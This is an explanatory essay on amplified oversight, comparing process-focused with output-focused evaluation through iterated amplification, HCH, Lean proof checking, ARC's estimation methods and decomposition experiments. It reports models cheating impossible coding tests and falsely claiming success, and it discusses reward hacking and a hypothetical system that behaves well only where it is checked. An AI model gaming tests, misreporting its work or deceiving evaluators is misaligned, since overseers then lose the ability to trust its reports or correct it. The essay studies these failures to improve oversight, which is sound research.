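# Judging an Amplified Overseer by Its Process Rather Than Its Outputs

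## What an amplified overseer is and why its answers are hard to check

An amplified overseer is a person or an AI model that judges an AI system's work with more help than a single judge would normally have. Suppose a reviewer must decide whether a research report written by AI systems is sound. The report describes four hundred experiments, the code behind them and a long statistical argument, and its conclusion is that a new AI model is safe to release. No single person could check all of it in the time available, and parts of it lie outside the reviewer's training. So the reviewer has twenty AI assistants. One reruns the code, another checks the statistics, and others look for experiments the report should have included. The reviewer then reads their findings and gives a verdict.

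An overseer is whoever judges an AI system's work, whether to train the system or to decide whether to rely on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the overseers are people who rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. The raters' judgment limits how well this works. Once a system's abilities exceed theirs, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the ratings can reward work that only looks good, such as misleading information or flattery. Methods that try to close this gap are called scalable oversight or amplified oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes their aim as using AI "to extend the reach of human judgement".

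The reviewer's verdict may well be better than any the reviewer could have reached alone, but it could still be wrong. Someone who wants to check it can examine either the verdict itself or the process that produced it.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes two ways to judge whether the output of a process has some property. In his example, some professors write a textbook on string theory, and a reader wants to know whether it is broadly accurate and up to date. The reader can work through the book and try to understand its claims, which is output-focused evaluation, or ask about the professors' reputation and the book's peer review, which is process-focused evaluation. A physicist can do both, but most other people have to rely on the reputation and peer review.

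In practice, people mix output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an employer's code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose, so it is adequate only if the employer also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that purely output-focused evaluation is hard to find even in theory, because it would have to be equally convincing no matter what produced the work.

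Carlsmith treats scalable oversight mainly as a way to strengthen output-focused evaluation, since the assistants help the overseer examine the work itself. But the reviewer's verdict is also an output, so it too can be evaluated either directly or through the process that produced it, which here is the reviewer plus twenty assistants. If nobody can tell whether the verdict is correct by examining it, the remaining evidence is about how the reviewer and the assistants work.

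Much of that evidence consists of structural arguments, which are arguments that a procedure will be reliable because of how its parts fit together, made without anyone having checked its results. An example is the claim that twenty specialised checkers will miss fewer errors than one generalist. This may be true, but it gives no error rate and depends on the unstated premise that the twenty checkers don't all overlook the same things.

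### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this sort of arrangement into a training method called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the job nor judge an attempt at it. The method starts with a person H and a model A.

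1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of A answers the smaller question. H can ask several more, and then writes an answer to the original question. H and the copies of A together form a composite system, Amplify(H, A).
3. Developers train A to produce directly the answer that Amplify(H, A) reached. This step is distillation: one model learns to reproduce the answers of a slower and larger procedure.
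4. The improved A replaces the old one as H's assistant, and the cycle starts again.

Training starts from an untrained model, A₀, and each round aims at Aₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(H, Aₙ). A₀ answers at random and doesn't help H, so A first learns from H to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into ones A has already learned, and A learns those answers in turn. Repeating this widens the range of questions A can answer. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and this model generates most of the training data.

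The worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the answers, H has to make value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. The method has no external score for a good answer, so the only standard is how H asks the questions and combines the answers.

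All of this assumes that H can coordinate several copies of A to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies that together do only "10% better" than one still provide a useful training signal, even if the arrangement is wasteful, and that human organisations often outperform individuals. However, adding a person to a model does not always help. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone.

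Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic problems. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must find where a given item ends up after k shuffles. A question about 2k shuffles can be split into asking where the item is after k shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after k more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples.

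This shows that the loop can run without collapsing, which was not obvious for a system that learns from its own assisted answers. It shows little about hard real-world questions. A hand-written algorithm played the part of H, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They could also confirm the result because they already had the right answers, which nobody would have for tasks beyond human scale.

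Distillation also makes it harder to trust the final model on the basis of the procedure that produced it. The trained A answers in one go, without the tree of subquestions, and its own way of reaching an answer will generally not resemble that tree. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But a structural argument about Amplify(H, A) then applies to A only if A imitates Amplify(H, A) well, including on questions unlike those in training. Christiano and colleagues also expect many applications to use Amplify(H, A) to score answers and to train A to get high scores. A model trained that way can also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the evaluation instead of doing the task.

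### HCH, the idealised limit

If every imitation were perfect and the loop ran forever, A would eventually stop changing, because it would already give the same answers as Amplify(H, A). Paul Christiano calls this end point HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question and can consult other people, each of whom can consult further people in the same way, and so on. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a massive tree of humans. If each person consults twenty others, the fourth layer below the top has 160,000 people.

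Nobody could build HCH because, as Hubinger notes, it would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. It is useful for separating two questions that the loop mixes together: whether the ideal would give good answers, and how close real training comes to it. Hubinger hopes that the ideal can be made safe, since it consists only of people whose conduct the designers control. He adds that much depends on which people are used and what instructions they follow, because the tree as a whole could carry out a harmful policy by accident or by someone's design. HCH might also be too weak, since some problems may need flashes of insight that no tree of consultations can reproduce.

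### Why direct checking runs out

Suppose the loop succeeds, and Amplify(H, A) now answers some class of questions better than H, A or any expert. Checking one of its answers requires telling right answers from wrong ones on that question, and Amplify(H, A) is by assumption the best available judge of that. Asking it the same question again tests only whether it is consistent.

Some answers avoid this problem because they are much easier to check than to find. The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" when they lack clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically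 flawed, and reviewing the safety report from the opening case involves at least two tasks of this kind. The reviewer has to judge how far results from artificial tests carry over to a model's behaviour in real use, and how much four hundred experiments are worth together when they share methods and assumptions. Even if every experiment is correct, the overall conclusion could be far too confident.

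One way to check an answer is to wait for later evidence. Physicists dropped the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory went against it, and Bowkis and colleagues credit this kind of repeated correction for much of the progress of science. Waiting is slow for a transit system, because evidence about its long-term results takes ten years to arrive. For a safety report, waiting may be useless, because the event that exposes the mistake could be the catastrophe the report ruled out.

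Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons why mistakes in AI-written research should be harder to spot than mistakes in human research, even without deliberate sabotage. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors will be ones people rarely make. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. And some arguments may be too hard for any human reader to understand. The failures they cite from 2026 models are cruder. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch most such failures fairly easily, so undetectable failures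 are for now a forecast, though one with a plausible mechanism.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a standard for adequate oversight, called informed oversight, in which the overseers know everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs and endorse those outputs only when they should. Amplified oversight aims to meet this standard for one input and one output at a time, mainly by using the AI system itself to make its reasons understandable. The overseer's knowledge therefore depends on help from the kind of system it is judging.

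Repeating the cycle adds another difficulty, because each round's judge comes from the round before. Suppose H habitually mistakes repeated runs of one test for independent evidence. A learns to accept reports that make this mistake. In the next round, H asks a copy of A to check the statistics, and the copy approves them. Comparing the new model with the system it imitates shows perfect agreement, because both make the same mistake. A later round can still correct it if a subquestion happens to expose it, but nothing in the loop ensures that this happens.

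Bowkis and colleagues describe the same pattern across generations of AI, in a plan where Agent 0 helps supply the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does so for Agent 2, and so on. Hubinger discusses a partial safeguard, in which the amplified overseer inspects the model for deception or other dangerous behaviour each time the training target changes. The overseer is then always at least as strong as the systems the model learned to imitate. However, the model may still become stronger than those systems, and even a weaker model might hide something.

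### Four methods, and a doubt about all of them

Proposals for amplified overseers draw on a few basic methods, often in combination. Decomposition splits a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it, so that no component (a person, a model or a single call to a model) has to handle the whole. It works only to the extent that the question can be split this way and someone can combine the answers.

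Voting means asking several judges the same question and taking the most common answer. The benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes, a condition that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also sets for teams of people and AI systems.

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its work instead of only on the final result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the research organisation Ought, recommends it for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, and argues that it would help prevent AI systems from gaming outcome measures.

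In debate, two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a false claim more easily than a dishonest one can defend it. Theorems support this under particular assumptions.

Carlsmith doubts that such techniques can bridge every gap in ability. He imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, trying to evaluate new research in string theory. Even if they split the job into many small ones and listen to AI systems debate the relevant points, they seem poorly placed to do it. Human string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. This is an intuition about an imagined case, and Carlsmith says it is an open question how far the techniques go. He also thinks the near-term task is substantially easier, because the research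 that most needs evaluating would be at the level of top human experts, who already judge each other's work. But those experts usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

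## What the process can tell you that the output cannot

The usefulness of knowing that a colleague is honest and careful depends on how well one can check their work directly. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose the reviewer of the safety report has a check that passes 95% of sound reports and 60% of flawed ones, and thinks that the process behind the report produces sound work half the time. Out of 1,000 reports, 475 sound ones and 300 flawed ones would pass, so a report that passes has a 475/775, or about 61%, chance of being sound. If the reviewer had good reason to think that the process produces sound work 90% of the time, 855 sound reports and 60 flawed ones would pass, and the chance would be about 93%.

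With a stricter check, which passes only 5% of flawed reports, the same knowledge about the process adds much less.

| | Process produces sound work 50% of the time | Process produces sound work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes 60% of flawed work | 61% | 93% |
| Check passes 5% of flawed work | 95% | 99% |

The odds that a passing report is sound equal the odds before the check multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for sound work to the pass rate for flawed work. That ratio is about 1.6 for the weak check and 19 for the strict one. Raising confidence in the process from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine in both cases, but process evidence changes the probability most when the output check is weak, because a strict check leaves little doubt to remove. Process evidence can still be worth having with a strict check if mistakes are serious enough. In this example, it cuts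 the number of flawed reports among 1,000 that pass the strict check from 50 to about 6.

The calculation treats the check's pass rates as fixed, but they often aren't. If developers trained the AI that wrote the report to pass this check, flawed reports might pass as often as sound ones. A pass would then be no evidence that the report is sound, and the reviewer's estimate would stay at 50% or 90%. So the reviewer needs to know something about the process even to judge how strong the check is.

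Output checks are especially weak in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, where people can only think and argue. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work, since disagreements last so long. He counts safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as at least partly conceptual.

### Proofs that a computer can check

If a check never passed flawed work, the prior would not matter. Even if only 1% of a source's proofs are sound, a check that passes 95% of sound proofs and one in a million flawed ones makes a passing proof 99.99% likely to be sound. Computer proof checkers come close to never passing a flawed proof. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026)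 presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

The AI proofs of 2026 show how little it can matter where a proof comes from. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow by proving that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost four working years to read them. The model was new and still in training, so it had little track record. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. That check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's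 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. This is expected, because Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs, so wrong papers end up among those without a formal version. Many correct papers also lack one, since OpenAI was still adding formal versions.

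A Lean check leaves two things to trust, one of which is that the formal statement means what the paper's theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof of the statement, but it accepts the statement itself as well-formed.

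The more common problem in the OpenAI release was Lean code that correctly proved something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems with Lean code. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more. A Lean expert can usually spot such mismatches quickly, but not always. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

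The kernel could also have a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator de Moura (2026), describes how AI systems became good at finding such bugs in 2026. Lean now includes four additional kernels, so users can recheck a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a mistake. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem without being told to, though some people had worried that agents would.

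The proof can be checked regardless of what produced it, but someone still has to read the statement it proves and choose the checkers, which is far less work than auditing 10,000 agents.

Even with a perfect proof, answering some questions requires examining how it was produced. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. Rechecking the proof would not settle who deserves credit, but examining the prompts, access logs and training data might.

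### Four kinds of process evidence

No proof checker can verify that a new AI model is safe to release, because nobody knows how to write that claim as a formal statement. The reviewer of the safety report therefore needs evidence about how the verdict was reached, and there are four main places to look for it.

The design of the procedure is the easiest part of the process to examine, because the reviewer can study it before anything runs. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. This guards against committing to the wrong answer at the start and never considering the other. It doesn't show how often a group would produce a convincing false proof. A design can rule out particular kinds of failure if its parts work as assumed, but people may not follow it.

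A record of one run, such as logs, messages and intermediate results, can show whether the process ran as designed. It might reveal that the assistant whose job was to rerun the code had only read it. In OpenAI's case, the record shows that the groups were not fully independent, although the initial design separated them, because staff used the company's coding tool Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. But records can be too long to read, or missing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offers 10 summaries of the model's reasoning for the 722 manuscripts, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the prompts are public for only those ten. Even a complete record can mislead, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

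A process's track record is how often it was right on cases that someone could check. Unlike the design or a single record, it can provide an error rate to use in Bayes' rule, though only within a margin. If a process errs with probability p on each case, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 300 correct verdicts out of 300 rule out error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out error rates above one in a million would take about three million verdicts, all correct.

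Leech and colleagues note that, besides the three withdrawals, 14 of OpenAI's papers needed repairs in the first days. That makes 17 out of 722, or about 2%, but this is a lower limit because it includes only the errors that someone had already found.

A more serious difficulty is that the reviewer wants to know about cases nobody can check. Carlsmith describes process-focused evaluation as a problem of generalising from areas where people can evaluate an AI system's work well to areas where they can't. One of his examples is an AI system that learns to imitate an expert researcher, Bob. If it would do what Bob does on new problems, people could trust it about as much as they trust Bob. Whether imitation carries over like this is an open question. Experiments could help answer it, but they would help less with a system that deliberately misleads its testers. Such a system could behave well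 wherever people can check it and badly elsewhere, so its whole track record would look good.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence about a model's internal computation might expose such a system, because it doesn't depend on catching bad behaviour in a test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate how a neural network behaves from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without sampling its outputs. According to one researcher's personal account of the work at ARC, the plan is to track new structure as it forms in the weights during training and use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Researchers would then train the model to lower that estimate. They wouldn't need any examples of the failure.

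The main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The account illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimate starts from the presumption that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the rest. The tests then settle the answer only for the numbers tested, so the overall estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. This could be badly wrong if the presumption is wrong, and nobody has proved the independence part of it. ARC is betting that whenever such a presumption fails, there is a reason that someone can find and build into the estimate.

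Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made this work for a simple kind of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes numbers through layers that each multiply them by weights and apply a fixed function. The usual way to find an MLP's average output is to run many random inputs through it. Wu and colleagues instead start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the approximate averages, spreads and higher-order statistics of the values inside the network.

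For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The paper's best method provably takes only time proportional to n/ε² under certain conditions, including that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which is encouraging for a project about rare disasters.

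However, these networks had random weights, and the researchers knew exactly how the inputs were distributed. Training puts structure into the weights that makes simple presumptions fail, and ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to handle that structure. ARC has also done little on realistic inputs or on how to define good behaviour mathematically, so the reviewer can't use this method on a safety report today.

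A single neuron can't be deceptive, so checking a network one neuron at a time would not rule out deception, which comes from how the neurons interact. ARC is looking for a way to break a model into pieces that are harmless on their own and can't combine to produce a bad outcome. Similarly, a structural argument about twenty assistants has to show that they can't produce a bad outcome together, even if each is harmless on its own.

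### Reliable compared with what?

Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* argued that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This view is called process reliabilism. Good eyesight and careful memory are reliable processes, unlike wishful thinking or guesswork. Goldman treated reasoning separately because its results depend on the beliefs that go into it. He required only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads to true conclusions when its inputs are true. The reviewer's final step also depends on its inputs, so the reviewer may combine twenty findings perfectly well and still reach a false verdict because three of them were wrong.

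On Goldman's basic reliabilist view, a process can justify a belief even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman simply believes that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief was still irrational. Whether or not BonJour was right, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence that the overseer is reliable, because reliability the developer has no evidence of won't help with the decision.

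Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a different objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes, correctly, that there is a maple tree near the house. Her process was an instance of seeing, of recognising a tree, of recognising a nearby maple in good light, and of forming a belief in the afternoon. Each type has its own success rate. Whether Smith's process was reliable therefore depends on which type counts, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose. A very broad type groups good eyesight with glimpses in fog. The narrowest type includes only this one event, so its success rate is 100% if Smith is right and 0% if she isn't.

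The reviewer's verdict raises the same problem. Suppose that teams of one person and twenty assistants are right in 90% of the reviews that someone later checked. They might be right in only 50% of the reviews where a model stronger than the assistants wrote the report. Both figures apply to the present review. A report that passes the weak check from the start of this section is 93% likely to be sound on the first figure and 61% on the second.

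Here the second figure looks better, because the author's strength plausibly affects how many errors the team misses. James Beebe (2004) generalised this sort of reasoning. He proposed using the broadest type that no further relevant fact would divide into groups with different success rates. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that this rule either gives no definite answer or becomes trivial, because one can always keep dividing until each group contains only true beliefs or only false ones. In practice, an overseer can divide cases using only facts available before anyone knows the right answer. But each division leaves fewer past cases to count, and a new kind of model may have none. Someone then has to judge which differences matter.

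### When following the procedure is enough

People sometimes defend a decision by saying that they followed the proper procedure. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) helps to explain when that is a good defence. Perfect procedural justice has a separate standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If several people want equal slices of a cake, for example, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The standard is that the court should convict only people who committed the crime, but even a careful trial can fail to meet it. Pure procedural justice has no separate standard. If gamblers place fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

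A safety review, like a trial, can be faultless and still reach the wrong verdict, since the review doesn't determine whether the model will cause serious harm. Iterated amplification can make this easy to forget, because it uses the amplified overseer's answer as its standard. That may be reasonable for some parts of a question. When H decides how much disruption a city should accept for a cheaper transit system, the answer may be acceptable largely because the procedure was fair. But the cost of the tunnels is a matter of fact, and no procedure can make a wrong estimate right. Even in pure procedural justice, where a fair procedure is all that makes a result fair, Rawls required that people actually carry out the procedure. A result that the procedure could have produced isn't enough, so a record of the run matters there too.

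The opposite mistake is to judge a procedure by how a single case turned out. In five experiments reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, together with the results. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the man dies. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so the result gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count in their ratings said that they shouldn't.

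Someone judging an AI overseer usually knows less than the overseer did when it made its decisions, so outcomes give them some evidence. But a few outcomes provide little evidence, and good ones can provide almost none if they were likely anyway. Suppose 95% of new models would do no serious harm. An overseer that approves every model without reading anything is then right 95% of the time. Its approvals of harmless models look exactly like an excellent overseer's, and the difference would show only on the harmful 5%.

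## Splitting a hard question into easy ones

In iterated amplification, the overseer reaches its verdict by decomposition, so the case for trusting the verdict is largely a case for splitting questions. That case rests on five premises:

1. Someone can split the question into pieces that are easier than the whole.
2. The components can answer the pieces they actually receive.
3. Correct answers to the pieces combine into a correct answer to the whole.
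4. Errors do not build up as the pieces multiply.
5. If the components behave well, so does the system they form.

### Why Christiano expects it to work

Paul Christiano argues from human organisations, which often outperform their individual members. Christiano and colleagues expect copies of a model to be easier to organise than people. Some tasks must be done in sequence, which is a problem for a team in a hurry, but copies of a model can work one after another. The copies also have no office politics or conflicting interests, because developers train each one only to solve the problem it receives.

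H can also ask further copies to help combine the answers. For the copies to answer well, their training has to cover every kind of subquestion that comes up, as well as the questions people care about. A model that has practised judging whole safety reports may be poor at judging whether one line of code drops failed runs from the results. Christiano and colleagues leave this coverage to the system's designer.

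Their experiments give some evidence about errors. The researchers wrote exact splits for all five algorithmic tasks. In one task, the model had to find the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions, many of which referred to other variables. The split was to look up the variable's definition and then ask for the values of the two variables in it. Each tree ended in basic facts, such as what a definition said, and H always received these correctly.

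Errors built up a little on harder questions, which needed more levels of splitting. Amplify(H, A) was slightly less accurate at each level than A was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from A to produce one of its own. Some splits included checks to limit this. To find the shortest path through a network, for example, the algorithm playing H compared two candidates for the first step and kept the closer one. If the step it received wasn't a real link in the network, it returned a question mark instead of a distance.

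These results support the premises about answering pieces, combining them and limiting errors, but only for problems the researchers already knew how to split perfectly.

### Finding the split

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) questions whether a good split always exists. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published his objections interspersed with Christiano's replies. He imagined a system of agents that each work for one day, starting with only arithmetic and clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. The only way he could see was for the agents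 to carry out, step by step, a program that understood calculus even though none of them did.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle this was to run the experiment. He expected such systems to do things that seemed even harder to him, though he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

In the comments, the dispute turned to how long each component gets to work. One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists working for a week each could reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could match a single scientist working for a week. In a week, a newcomer has time to learn what the others have found and add to it. The reply was that a team can split up knowledge as well as work. For example, if a theory has to satisfy two constraints, a different person could keep track of each.

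Later in 2018, researchers working with Ought recruited 103 programmers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both an insight and working code. One of these programmers working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Instead, each worked for ten minutes and then handed over their notes and code to someone who had seen none of it.

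The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. On the longest attempt, 41 people took turns and made good progress. But one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and nobody found the mistake in ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

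This is weak evidence against decomposition. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, which means many attempts got less than an hour of work. The players had little practice, and nobody carefully compared them with people working alone. But unlike the models in Christiano's experiments, the players had to work out for themselves how to split each puzzle, and they usually didn't find a split that worked in ten-minute pieces.

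Teams of AI agents now face the same problem. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving every arrangement the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time. One agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

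On a planning task in the computer game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while teams of agents succeeded between 17% and 35% of the time. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, although the lookup was instant, and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, had a necessary job, even though the split looks sensible.

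However, the fixed budget makes this a harder test than Christiano's argument requires. Messages between the agents used up computation that a single agent could spend on the task, whereas his argument only requires the team to do better with unlimited computation. Kim and colleagues show that teams can waste effort when they split a task badly, but they don't show that extra effort couldn't make up for it. Newer models have also surpassed the ones they used. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 are stronger evidence that a large team can divide up hard work, at least when a computer can check the result.

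### Answering the pieces and putting them together

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) also tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Each judge saw one step at a time, never the whole review, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. A claim passed only if every step passed.

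The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true and 25 false. Judges who saw a claim with no argument had a median confidence of 50%, so they couldn't tell which claims were true. With the full two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The rule took nearly the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With a more ordinary-looking rule, which took the 25th percentile and required at least 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on the rule.

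The mistakes show that splitting can fail even when the judge reasons well, because the judge sees only short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the critic meant these as insults to immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, such as a character who had finished college, but they were too scattered for the second expert to fit into a short quotation.

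In another false claim, a critic was glad that a film's political statement was spreading despite a ban in China. The smaller claims described the film's politics and the critic's excitement that the film was spreading, and together they seemed to prove the larger claim. But the critic was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument showed that the politics was the reason. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence like this. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

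A true claim could also fail because no small piece of the review supported it. One critic showed that he liked a film by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, and no single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality. Similarly, assistants could check each experiment in the safety report correctly without noticing an assumption that all the experiments share.

Ought warned against applying the results to a broad range of claims. Its staff wrote the claims and arguments, were told to choose claims that suited two-level arguments, and stayed close to the text. Some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, although Ought excluded those who reported that this had influenced them. The study also didn't establish that two levels worked better than one, although the method is meant to settle harder questions with deeper trees. It therefore gives modest support to the idea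 that people can judge pieces of an argument in isolation when someone else has already split it up.

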